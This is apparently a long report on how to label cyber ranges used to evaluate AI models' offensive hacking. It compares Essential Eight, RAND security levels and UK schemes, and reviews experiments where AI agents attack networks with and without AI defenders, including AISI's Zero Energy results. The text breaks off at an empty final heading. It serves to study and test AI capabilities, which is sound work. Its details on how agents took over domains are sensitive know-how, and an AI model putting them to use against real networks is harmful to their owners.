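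## Do schemes that define levels by the attacker fit test environments better?

Some schemes define each level by the attacker it should stop. Their requirements suit a cyber range better than the NIST Tiers do, because many are technical settings that an assessor can test. The attacker descriptions fit AI much less well, and using them to rate a model can lead to circular reasoning.

### Australia's Essential Eight

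The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. It wrote the Essential Eight for office networks connected to the internet, so the scheme would suit The Last Ones better than the industrial systems in Cooling Tower. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* (2021) names the eight strategies:

- Patch applications.
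- Patch operating systems.
- Use multi-factor authentication.
- Restrict administrator privileges.
- Control applications, so that only approved programs run.
- Restrict Microsoft Office macros, which are small programs inside documents.
- Harden user applications, such as browsers and PDF readers.
- Make regular backups.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, last revised in November 2023) defines four levels that an organization can reach. The table summarizes the attackers the model describes.

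| Maturity level | Attacker the level addresses |
|---|---|
| Zero | None; the network has weaknesses that a Level One attacker could exploit |
| One | Uses widely available tools and looks for any easy victim |
| Two | Spends more time on each target and on better tools; gets around weak multi-factor authentication |
| Three | Relies much less on public tools, adapts to the target's particular defenses and exploits new flaws quickly |

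ASD tells organizations to consider attackers' methods and targeting rather than particular groups, because a skilled group may use basic methods on an easy target. It also warns that Level Three won't stop an attacker who invests enough time, money and effort.

### One strategy through the levels

Administrator privileges show how the requirements grow.

| | Level One | Level Two | Level Three |
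|---|---|---|---|
| New settings | Separate accounts and environments for administrative work; no internet or email for most administrator accounts | Removal of access after 45 days without use; administration through a gateway machine; long, unique passwords for local administrator accounts; central logs | Dedicated administrator workstations; privileges only for as long as a task needs them; four Windows features that protect memory and stored logins |
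| New work for staff | Checking first requests for access | Yearly renewal of access; analysis of logs from internet-facing servers; incident reports and response | Analysis of logs from all other servers and from workstations |
| Total requirements | 7 | 20 | 29 |
| Testable on a range | 6 | 13 | 20 |

The steps match the attackers fairly closely. A Level Three attacker who controls one machine will look for administrators' logins stored on it, and the Windows features make those logins harder to steal. Unique local passwords, a Level Two requirement, were one of the two changes that protected the locked-down version of the invented accounting firm.

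Nine of the 29 requirements need people. An active defender could demonstrate four of them during a test by analyzing logs from the three kinds of machine and deciding which events are real incidents. AISI's Zero Energy had a dedicated administrator workstation, as Level Three requires, but no one to analyze logs. On a strict reading, it couldn't be rated above Level One for this strategy.

Patching requirements are easy to test, but the result depends on the test date. Every level requires critical flaws in internet-facing services to be patched within 48 hours. For the operating systems of desktops and internal servers, the deadline is one month at Levels One and Two, and Level Three shortens it to 48 hours if the flaw is critical or a working exploit exists. A range that was fully patched and then left alone could therefore drop from Level Three to Level Zero in little more than a month.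 AISI took far longer than a month to build and secure Zero Energy. An evaluator should publish the date of the last patches with the test date.

### The weakest strategy sets the level

ASD expects an organization to reach the same level in all eight strategies before it moves up, so the overall level is the lowest of the eight:

$$L = \min(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_8)$$

The Australian Signals Directorate's assessment guide is equally strict within a strategy, where one ineffective requirement is enough to fail the level. An organization may substitute a measure that gives equivalent protection, but it may not simply accept the risk. If it accepts the risk for a whole strategy, such as multi-factor authentication, its overall level is Zero.

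This rule makes sense for a company, because attackers can choose the easiest way in, but it works badly for a test with a single goal. The accounting firm has no backups, so it would be at Level Zero even if the other seven strategies were at Level Three, although backups don't affect whether an agent can copy a tax record. The rule can also be too lenient on a closed network. All the Level One requirements for multi-factor authentication concern online services, which the firm doesn't have, so its administrators' password-only logins wouldn't count against it until Level Two. An evaluator would do better to report a level for each of the eight strategies than a single overall level.

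The meaning of a level has also changed over time. In the November 2023 revision, the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) put more emphasis on urgent patches after assessing how quickly attackers exploit flaws. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports complaints that such revisions made organizations appear to go backwards when their security hadn't deteriorated. ASD official Chris Horlyck confirmed that this had happened. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that ASD attributed the lower number of federal bodies at Level Two in 2025 than in 2023 to the revision. Labeling a range "Level Two" is therefore incomplete without the Essential Eight version.

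### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) wrote its levels for the much narrower purpose of protecting the weights of advanced AI models from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

RAND began with five categories of attacking operation, ranked by resources and capability. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights and, with experts' help, scored how feasible each was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally assigned a measure against an attack to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that attack, then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

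| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multi-factor authentication, commercial endpoint security |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Hardware security keys for sensitive access, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to the weights only through a restricted interface, decoy systems |
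| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Special facilities and hardware, planned years ahead |

The SL5 examples come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), part of an ongoing effort to turn the top level into detailed requirements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to protect research ideas, which someone can leak in a short conversation.

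A range could reproduce the isolated storage and the restricted interface, and an evaluator could test whether a model gets the weights out. This test would be useful to AI developers. But 15 of RAND's 38 attacks involve physical access, suppliers or human intelligence such as bribery, and an ordinary range has no guards or employees. Calling it "an SL3 range" would therefore greatly overstate what the test could show. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

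### The UK schemes

The NCSC designed Cyber Essentials against common attacks from the internet, with five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. Its two levels differ by assessment method rather than by attacker. For the basic certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of machines, for example by scanning for missing updates and checking whether test malware gets through.

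The scheme requires organizations to fix serious flaws within 14 days of an update's release. Since April 2026, an organization automatically fails if it misses that deadline or leaves multi-factor authentication off on a cloud service that offers it. The deadline is easy to apply to a range, but the authentication rule doesn't apply to a network like Zero Energy, which has no cloud services.

A range could probably meet nearly all the technical requirements of Cyber Essentials, and the Plus tests are close to what an evaluator would want to run anyway. The label would indicate only modest defenses, since the scheme doesn't require network monitoring. But "passed the Cyber Essentials Plus technical tests" would be much clearer than "weakly defended", and many UK organizations would know what it meant.

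The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework is for organizations that run essential services, and it covers much more. An assessor judges each security outcome as achieved, not achieved or, in many cases, partly achieved, using a list of indicators for each of these results. A regulator can set a profile of the results it expects. The enhanced profile is for organizations that face more capable attackers, and it is more demanding than the basic profile.

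This resembles a NIST Profile, but the indicators give an assessor more to check. Unlike Cyber Essentials, the framework also covers monitoring and response. But its outcomes on leadership, suppliers and staff training have no equivalent on a range, so an evaluator could report individual outcomes but couldn't claim either profile.

| Scheme | Directly testable on a range | Not testable on an ordinary range |
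|---|---|---|
| Essential Eight | Patches, administrator restrictions, application control, macro and browser settings, backups | Approval of access requests, regular scans over time, incident reports to managers |
| RAND's levels | Login security, isolated storage, restricted interfaces, limits on outgoing data | Guards, staff screening, supplier security |
| Cyber Essentials | Most of the five controls | Staff procedures for granting and removing access |
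| Cyber Assessment Framework | Settings and monitoring behind the protection and detection outcomes | Leadership, suppliers, training |

### The case for these schemes

These schemes avoid several problems with the other frameworks. ASD and the NCSC have set a patching deadline, so an evaluator doesn't have to invent one as they would with NIST. An Essential Eight level also describes what an organization has implemented, unlike a CIS implementation group.

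ASD also ranks the evidence for each requirement. A policy document or a verbal assurance is poor evidence, a copy of the settings is fair, and the live settings are good. Excellent evidence comes from a simulated activity, such as trying to run an unapproved program to see whether the network blocks it. As with tests of alert coverage, evaluators can gather excellent evidence more easily on a range than most companies can on their own networks.

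Schemes that define levels by the attacker probably appeal mainly because they connect test results to a threat. A minister or company director can act on a finding that a model got into a network built to stop criminal gangs, if the finding is true, but has little use for knowing that it defeated 20 particular settings.

### The circularity objection

If a model breaks into a range that meets every requirement of Maturity Level Two, the model may be more capable than a Level Two attacker, or the safeguards may be weaker than ASD thought. ASD judged that these safeguards would stop Level Two attackers, but the test included no such attackers, and a competent human criminal might also have got in. An evaluator who concludes that the model is more capable than a Level Two attacker is assuming that ASD's judgment was correct.

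If an evaluator rates every attacker who gets through Level Two defenses as better than Level Two, no break-in can show that those defenses are too weak for the level.

Attackers with a different mix of skills make this problem worse. RAND ranks attackers on a single scale, where each category has all the abilities of those below it. RAND calls this a simplification, and even human attackers don't fit the scale neatly. For example, RAND put disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates in the same category because defending against them takes comparable investment, though some of the measures differ.

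A made-up example shows how defining levels by the attacker can go wrong when the attacker is an AI. Attackers are scored out of 10 for finding flaws and for stealth. Level One attackers score 2 on both, Level Two attackers 4 and Level Three attackers 6. To get into a network, an attacker has to beat the scores of the attackers the network was built to stop, but stealth matters only if someone is watching. The AI scores 8 for finding flaws and 1 for stealth, so it can get into a Level Three network that nobody is watching but not a Level One network that someone is.

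| Network built to stop | Scores to beat | AI, with someone watching | AI, with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level One attackers | 2 and 2 | Fails | Gets in |
| Level Two attackers | 4 and 4 | Fails | Gets in |
| Level Three attackers | 6 and 6 | Fails | Gets in |

The AI seems better than a Level Three attacker on the unwatched networks but no better than a Level One attacker on the watched ones. Both ratings are wrong because they put two separate skills on one scale. Real models are less extreme, but their skills also seem to improve at different rates. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more at finding and exploiting flaws than at evasion.

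Cost causes a similar problem. ASD describes Level Two attackers as fairly conservative with time, money and effort, which is a sensible assumption about people who do the work themselves. But an attempt on The Last Ones costs little enough that an amateur with a capable model could afford the persistence these schemes associate with much better attackers. In an essay for the think tank IFP, RAND's researchers themselves expect AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources.

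ASD's advice to consider methods instead of groups helps a little. An evaluator could check the record of a run to see whether the model used public exploits, stolen passwords or flaws it had discovered itself. That evidence wouldn't depend on the range's label, but it wouldn't place the model at one level either, since a single run could include methods from all three levels.

### Dropping the attacker from the label

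The best reply is to keep the levels' requirements and drop their descriptions of attackers. Whether administrators can work only from dedicated workstations doesn't depend on who is attacking. Testers could then label an environment without assuming how an AI compares with a criminal gang. For example, a label could read, "Essential Eight, November 2023 version, administrator privileges: 17 of 20 technical requirements verified on the day of the test; nobody analyzed the logs", followed by the three failures.

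The Queensland Government already does something similar outside AI testing. Its *Essential Eight guideline* says the state found the maturity model too inflexible and instead considers how effective the controls are.

I think this reply succeeds against the circularity, but it has a price.

The director who wanted to know about criminal gangs now gets a list of settings, and the choice of settings still reflects human attackers. Two of the eight strategies mainly protect employees from malicious documents and websites, so they matter little on a range with no employees. ASD requires logs to be read only as quickly as is reasonably practicable with an organization's resources, but an AI agent can finish an attack in hours. An evaluator should therefore add a line for response time and mark the strategies that the attack never tested.

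ASD is now dropping the single grade too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials* announcement describes the successor it launched in October 2026 as an evolution of the Essential Eight, and ASD will maintain both during the transition. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organizations will report their security area by area, with effectiveness ratings backed by evidence such as independent tests. That is close to what a range needs, but the new framework also sets outcomes and lets organizations choose the safeguards, so evaluators would have to write their own thresholds, as they do with NIST. The November 2023 list may remain more useful than its successor for labeling ranges. ASD warns that old versions go out of date as attackers improve, which gives companies good reason to move on, but a fixed list makes it easier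 to compare tests from year to year.

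## How should a label record defenders who respond during the test?

A list of safeguards can't show how defenders respond, and the same tools give very different results depending on who acts on the alerts. The invented accounting firm would get the same detection coverage with or without an analyst watching, even though the analyst alone made the watched version much harder to break into.

AISI's test on a copy of its own research platform shows that the presence of monitoring tells a reader little. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the agent started with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, and that one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behavior,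 including repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI doesn't report that anyone acted on these alerts, and its own security staff were helping to run the exercise. The test therefore provides good evidence of what the two monitoring systems detected, but none of how AISI's defenders would respond.

RAND's call for evaluations with active defenders also rests on a test that had none. RAND gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, challenges that researchers had earlier given to people. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the human trial, which AISI commissioned. Nearly all of the 157 participants failed the harder challenges, even with AI chatbots to help. This contrast strongly suggests that passive targets are becoming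 too easy, but it can't show how much a defender would slow an agent down.

### AI defenders on the same networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measures the effect of defenders by comparing attacks on the same networks with and without them. On static ranges, where nobody defends, attacker success ranged from 41% to 100%. The 41% comes from eight networks on MHBench, an open-source range platform, where Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (hidden strings that prove access).

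The researchers then added AI defenders to two of the eight networks, in three different placements. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides:

| Defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines | Defenders' cost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | None |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
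| One agent with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

A single agent on one machine achieved little because the attacker could usually go through another machine with the same weakness. The paper also reports flag denial, the share of flags that the attacker failed to capture, but this measure overstates the effect of weak defenders. An agent on one database server scored 33% flag denial on the larger network, although the attacker captured the same 20 flags as it did with no defender.

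The zeros also need a caveat because, on the larger network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so completely that every server became unreachable. That is closer to disconnecting the network than to defending it, and the defenders could do it without an alert.

The other defended tests used two ranges from the company CYBER RANGES. These have fewer machines (about 20 and about 15), but the researchers consider them more complex and realistic. In these tests, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a plan of the network and administrator logins.

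| Range | Defender | Machines the attacker controlled | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military | None | 16 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

On the enterprise range, the Opus defender changed every password in Active Directory but left the default logins on the monitoring system. The attacker found a new password in that system's records and took over the domain. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, but locked itself out of its own machine four hours in.

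In the military tests, the attacker had about seven times as long without a defender as with one, so the results are not clear evidence that the defenders worked. In its first undefended session, just over four hours long, the attacker took only three machines. The Opus defender probably helped, since it noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender never noticed the attack and put its firewall rules on its own machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its zero result mainly to protections already on the range, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. If a label recorded only "AI defender present", readers would credit the defender with the effect of those protections.

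The paper's headline result is that defenders cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to be the six enterprise machines as a share of the earlier eleven. That range leaves out the weak single-machine placements and the enterprise run with alias2-mini, in which the attacker did as well as with no defender.

Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, and three work for CYBER RANGES. But the paper declares no competing interests. It acknowledges that its attackers were noisy even when told to be stealthy, so the tests probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect quieter attackers.

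### Preparation or response?

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a larger study on the same two ranges, suggests that the defenders' preparation mattered more than their reactions. Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five state-backed hacking groups, and each imitation attacked each range twice, once against each defender model, for 20 runs in total. Both ranges had the same kinds of defensive software, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start. The researchers come largely from the same two companies.

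The attacker compromised the enterprise range in all ten runs, taking 2 to 12 machines. On the military range, the researchers classified each of the ten runs as defended or a stalemate. The attacker took no machines in nine of them, and in the other it took two after the defender's session had ended.

Balassone and colleagues credit the separation between parts of the military network with confining the attackers to its outer edge. On the enterprise range, they found that changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack was the most useful defensive action. Where defenders left the passwords unchanged, attackers used the tools against the network, as they did with the endpoint management tool in eight of the ten enterprise runs.

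Fast detection didn't reliably help. After the quickest detection, at 8 minutes, the attacker still went on to take every machine, including the defender's own. In another run, the attacker took over the whole domain in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed.

The paper calls network layout the sole determinant of who won, but two ranges are too few to establish that. The ranges also had different passwords, and the defender model affected the damage, with an average loss of 4.6 enterprise machines under Opus and 9.8 under alias2-mini. Still, the result is a serious problem for any label based on tools, because "central alerting, endpoint monitoring and an AI defender" would describe both ranges equally well, yet the attacker won every run on one and almost none on the other.

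### Did the services have to keep running?

A defender can stop nearly any attack by switching everything off, so a label should state whether that was allowed. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents attacked each other's server while defending their own. The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases. The figure fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping the server's services fully available, and to 15.2% when it required keeping the opponent out as well.

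The same trade-off appears in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which covers 134 runs. The defender that most limited the attacker's damage also caused the most disruption. A more conservative version that disabled fewer machines scored best overall.

One way to handle this is to put both kinds of harm into one score. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, calculate a network's resilience at each moment as

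$$R = P \cdot M \cdot (1 - 0.2D)$$

Here $P$ falls as the attacker gains access to more machines, $M$ falls as the attacker damages what the network exists to protect, and $D$ rises when the defender isolates or restarts machines that the attacker hasn't reached. All three run from 0 to 1. The final score is the average of $R$ over the run, so a defender gets more credit for stopping an attacker early than for cleaning up just before the end.

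The weight of 0.2 is a judgment about how much disruption matters. A defender that kept the attacker out completely but needlessly isolated the whole network could still score 0.8, unless $M$ also accounted for the lost services. A hospital would probably give disruption more weight. It is safer for a label to report disruption separately, for example as the number of machines isolated and the minutes each service was down.

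### The fields

The experiments suggest ten things a label should record about response. The middle column of the table fills them in for the watched version of the accounting firm, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for the accounting firm | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | One human analyst | Two AI models lost very different numbers of machines on the same range |
| Hours of watch | The whole of every attempt | One attacker broke through after the defender's session ended |
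| Powers | Can isolate machines; can't change passwords | Some responses leave the attacker a way back in |
| Head start | None | Defenders used 30 minutes to change passwords and firewall rules |
| Knowledge of the test | Knows the week but not the hour | A defender who expects an attack probably reads alerts more closely |
| Time to detect | Median 12 minutes; detected in 9 of 10 attempts | Slow detection may come after the attacker has finished |
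| Time to contain | Median 8 minutes after detection | Detection alone doesn't stop anything |
| Effect of detection on the run | The run continues | Stopping early assumes that containment would have worked |
| Required services | Email and file server; no outages | Switching everything off is an easy way to win |
| Attacks on the defender | Allowed | Attackers took over defenders' tools and machines |

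The "Who responds" entry should be more specific than "human" or "AI". *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes automated defenders that follow a fixed script, plan from a model of the network, learn by trial and error, or use a language model. The type can determine the result. In one BlueSTAR experiment, a rule-based defender cut off an attacker's connection three times, and each time the attacker came back with the same stolen login. A language-model defender that kept a record of its earlier actions recognized the pattern. It isolated the machine and recommended a password change, which stopped the third attempt.

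That case also shows why a defender's powers matter. However quickly it acts, a defender that can only end sessions can't contain an attacker who has a working password. But broad powers are risky too. Boboila and colleagues fed raw logs to a small language model in a trial that didn't carry out the model's decisions, and 313 of the 469 actions it proposed would have isolated the defender's own machine.

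Times to detect and contain belong together. If $T_{goal}$ is how long the attacker needs to reach the goal undisturbed, the attacker gets there first when

$$T_{goal} < T_{detect} + T_{contain}$$

The Opus defender on the military range took 32 minutes to detect the attacker and 16 to contain it, and the 48-minute total was fast enough. In the run where detection took 8 minutes, the attacker was never contained, so the total was infinite. An evaluator should start the detection clock at the attacker's first action and stop the containment clock when the attacker can no longer make progress, because blocking one address may only delay it.

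The median detection time must include attempts in which nobody noticed the attacker. In the 2026 threat-group study, the defender detected the attacker in seven of the ten enterprise runs, with a median time of 35 minutes. If the other three count as longer than any measured time, the median for all ten rises to about 85 minutes. Reporting only the median for detected attacks would make a defender look better the more attacks it missed.

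A run that ends at the first alert measures whether the agent can stay unnoticed, so the label should describe the result that way and leave the time to contain blank. Some evaluators may prefer to end runs this way because it is simple and needs no defender, but the 8-minute detection would then have counted as a successful defense, even though the attacker took the whole network.

### SOC maturity and real response times

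SOC-CMM is a free, spreadsheet-based self-assessment of maturity for security operations centers, but most of what it covers is not relevant to a range. A guide from the company Andrews lists five domains (business, people, process, technology and services) with 27 aspects in total. The maturity scale runs from 0 (nonexistent) to 5 (optimizing).

SOC-CMM has one advantage over C2M2 for this purpose, which is that an organization can get credit for advanced capabilities without completing the lower levels first. A range with excellent alerting therefore wouldn't score zero just because it lacked written procedures. An evaluator could probably score parts of the technology and services domains, but the business and people domains have little meaning for an AI agent that runs for six hours.

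Even for a real SOC, a maturity score doesn't give a response time. A team that scores 4 for its processes might isolate a machine in five minutes on a weekday and in two hours on a Sunday night. *Capability Maturity Measurement of a Security Operations Center through Analysis Detection* (Vos, 2022) takes a more promising approach by connecting maturity to live tests, in which hired attackers watch for signs that the SOC is analyzing them. On a range, the evaluator can see both sides and time the response directly.

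For context, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports that attackers were in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11. Mandiant links the rise in this "dwell time" to intruders who hide on devices at the edge of the network, where the usual monitoring is often missing.

Fourteen days is 630 times as long as the 32 minutes on the military range. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary companies, because Mandiant's figures rarely include intrusions that a SOC stops within minutes, since these rarely need an outside investigator. Still, in a six-hour test, a team that needs days to notice an intruder has the same effect as no team. A range without a SOC, such as Zero Energy, may therefore be a fair model of how many organizations respond to a fast attack, though a poor one of a company with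 a good SOC.

A good response also has to be very fast. Boboila and colleagues cite figures that real attackers take 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Even the successful defender on the military range took longer than 29 minutes to detect its attacker.

### Can anyone repeat the test?

Human defenders change during an evaluation. Analysts get tired and bored over ten six-hour attempts, which take 60 hours to watch. They also learn the layout of the range and the agent's habits, so they defend differently in the tenth attempt than in the first. Learning improves their defense while tiredness and boredom weaken it, but there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

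A fresh team for each attempt would prevent learning between attempts but add differences in skill, which is one of the problems RAND warns about. A compromise that needs fewer people is to use a few teams, vary the order in which they face different models, and publish the result of each attempt with the team and its number of previous attempts. Shifts with no attack would also keep the analysts from assuming that every alert is a real attack.

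AI defenders don't get tired, and an evaluator can erase their memory between attempts. Their results can be fairly steady. Boboila and colleagues found little variation in scores when they ran four of their seven attack scenarios three times each, though they ran the other three only once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed that defenses varied between runs and recommended statistical evaluation, but they report only one run for each combination of defender and range on the CYBER RANGES networks.

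The bigger problem is that the available AI models keep changing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see this as an advantage, because attackers and defenders draw on the same advances and the range should therefore stay difficult. That may keep a range useful for longer, but it makes results from different dates hard to compare. Suppose an evaluator tests a spring and an autumn model in both roles, with these invented rates of attacker success:

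| | Spring defender | Autumn defender |
|---|---|---|
| Spring attacker | 30% | 10% |
| Autumn attacker | 60% | 30% |

The newer attacker succeeds twice as often as the older one against the same defender. An evaluator who always used the newest model on both sides would report 30% twice and might conclude that nothing had changed. The difference appears only in the other two cells, and filling them in requires the old defender to still be available.

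Developers retire hosted models, so an evaluator who wants a stable reference should keep a scripted defender or a model whose weights can be stored. The scripted defender will be weaker, as the returning attacker in the BlueSTAR experiment showed, but its strength will stay the same from year to year. Platforms can disappear too. Hack The Box has discontinued Battlegrounds, which hosted the 23 matches between AI teams, so nobody can repeat them there.

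For an AI defender, the "who responds" entry should give the exact model version, tools and instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave both of their defender models instructions they had developed with Opus, and they think alias2-mini would have done better with its own. If so, part of the gap between the two models on the enterprise range came from the instructions, and another laboratory that gave alias2-mini different instructions would be testing against a different defender.

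## How would an assessor label a real range, step by step?

To label a range, an assessor records the test's assumptions, checks each safeguard on the running network, and publishes the results under each framework along with the known deviations. The frameworks cover most of the items on the label, such as patches, logins and alerts. But they were designed for organizations, so they leave out facts about the test itself, such as what the attacker knows at the start and which systems are off limits. An older framework from MITRE covers those facts.

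### When does a finding carry over?

Bodeau, Graubart and Heinbockel (2013), in *Mapping the Cyber Terrain*, proposed a way to decide whether evidence from one setting applies in another. They wrote mainly for people who test defenses, but the method works for a test of an attacker too. It compares three environments:

- The claims environment is the setting that a claim assumes, often without stating it.
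- The evaluation environment is the setting of the test, such as a laboratory or a cyber range.
- The real world is the setting where someone wants to rely on the result.

Suppose an evaluator claims that a model can steal tax records from a small accounting firm, based on a test in which nobody monitored the alerts on the invented firm's network. The claim holds for firms where nobody reads the alerts. The owners of a firm that pays a security company to watch its alerts day and night learn little from the result, even if their machines are identical to those in the test.

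The framework describes each environment under three headings. The threat heading covers the attacker's abilities, goals and behavior. The technical heading covers the machines, connections, defensive tools and weaknesses. The operational heading covers the organization's work, the people who run and defend the network, and the actions those people can take.

The assessor grades each entry on concreteness and comprehensiveness. Concreteness is the amount of real detail, ranging from abstract through notional and representative to fully realized. Comprehensiveness is the share of the possibilities that the description covers, ranging from fragmentary through partially specified to fully specified. For example, a range whose only security tool is a real, working firewall would have fully realized but fragmentary defenses.

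Bodeau and colleagues apply the grades to Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. They grade the certified product as fully realized and fully specified, and the systems that customers might connect it to as only notional and partially specified. The scheme doesn't cover defenders' actions. A certificate is therefore good evidence about the product but much weaker evidence about the network where it is installed.

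Higher grades aren't always better, because results from a very specific environment are hard to apply elsewhere. The framework also sets no threshold for a match, so two assessors could agree on every entry for a range and still disagree about whether a missing cloud service matters.

Bodeau and colleagues considered the threat the hardest part to represent faithfully, since a script or a team of testers usually has to imitate the attacker. This is easier in an AI evaluation because the model being tested is the attacker of interest. The main uncertainties are then who would use the model in the real world, under what restrictions, and with how much money.

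### The procedure

The assessor should finish the first three steps before any model attempts the range, and every attempt should start from the same saved copy of the network.

1. Fix the scope. Name the range and its version, the machines that belong to it, and the goal that counts as success. Note anything off limits, such as the evaluator's own control servers.
2. List the assets and safeguards. The design documents should give every machine, type of account, network zone and security tool, with versions and settings.
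3. Mark what doesn't apply, with a reason. A range without cloud accounts can't have multi-factor authentication on them, but a range without a SOC still has machines that a SOC would watch, so the SOC is missing and not inapplicable.
4. Verify by test. Try each safeguard on the running range instead of relying on its configuration file, and give this work to someone who didn't build the range.
5. Score each framework separately. The label needs CSF outcomes with evidence, the testable CIS safeguards, tested alert coverage and the response fields, with no overall total.
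6. Record the deviations, including those that the evaluator considers harmless.
7. State the starting position, both as designed and as it turned out. This includes the attacker's accounts, the systems it can reach, any documents about the network, its tools, and its limits on time and tokens.
8. Date the label. Give the dates of the test and of the last patches, and the version of each framework.

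The assessor should then compare the records of the runs with the label. A capable agent tries far more things than an assessor has time for, so the runs are the most thorough check of the defenses. If an agent reached a machine that the label implies was unreachable, the assessor should correct the label and keep the result.

This short label need not take much paperwork. Bodeau and colleagues warn against treating their long tables of questions as questionnaires, and they expect many questions to go unanswered in any one project. They consider a short, clear statement enough, and think that knowing which questions a project left out helps readers compare results.

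### What happened on Zero Energy

AISI announced the Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture.

According to Help Net Security, the network has three Active Directory forests, for the company's corporate, management and research parts. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory system, so control of one doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the others. The company uses single sign-on, which lets users reach many services through one central login. The range also has a dedicated administrator workstation, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated endpoint protection.

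AISI did not deliberately build in a path to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing a summary by Madrobot, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route. The tests soon showed that there was at least one.

The agents received only their objective, which was to recover the stored password hash for the research domain's main administrator account.

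| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. These samples are small, but the results are very consistent. A model that succeeded only 75% of the time would have about a 3% chance of solving 12 runs out of 12.

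AISI observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it hadn't seen on earlier ranges. It called the findings a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper might improve their results. But the models might do worse on other hardened networks, because parts of Zero Energy were easier than AISI had intended.

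### Zero Energy in MITRE's terms

These are plausible grades for the range, though another assessor might move some of them by a step:

| Feature | Zero Energy | Concreteness | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Three named models with their cyber safeguards off | Fully realized | Partially specified |
| Network | Working Windows systems; no cloud identity, real users or old systems | Representative | Partially specified |
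| Defensive tools | Endpoint protection, installed and running | Fully realized | Fragmentary |
| The company's work | Commercial research, in general terms | Abstract | Fragmentary |
| Defenders and their actions | None | Not represented | Not represented |

The grade "representative" fits the network especially well. Bodeau and colleagues use it for a system with real components and connections that lacks outside interfaces, some of its components, or the legacy of old configuration decisions. Zero Energy lacked all three to some extent. AISI also ran every test without internet access.

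A reader could learn a good deal from this test about whether a model can defeat both single sign-on and separate forests, but almost nothing about how a research company would react to the attack.

### What the public record supports

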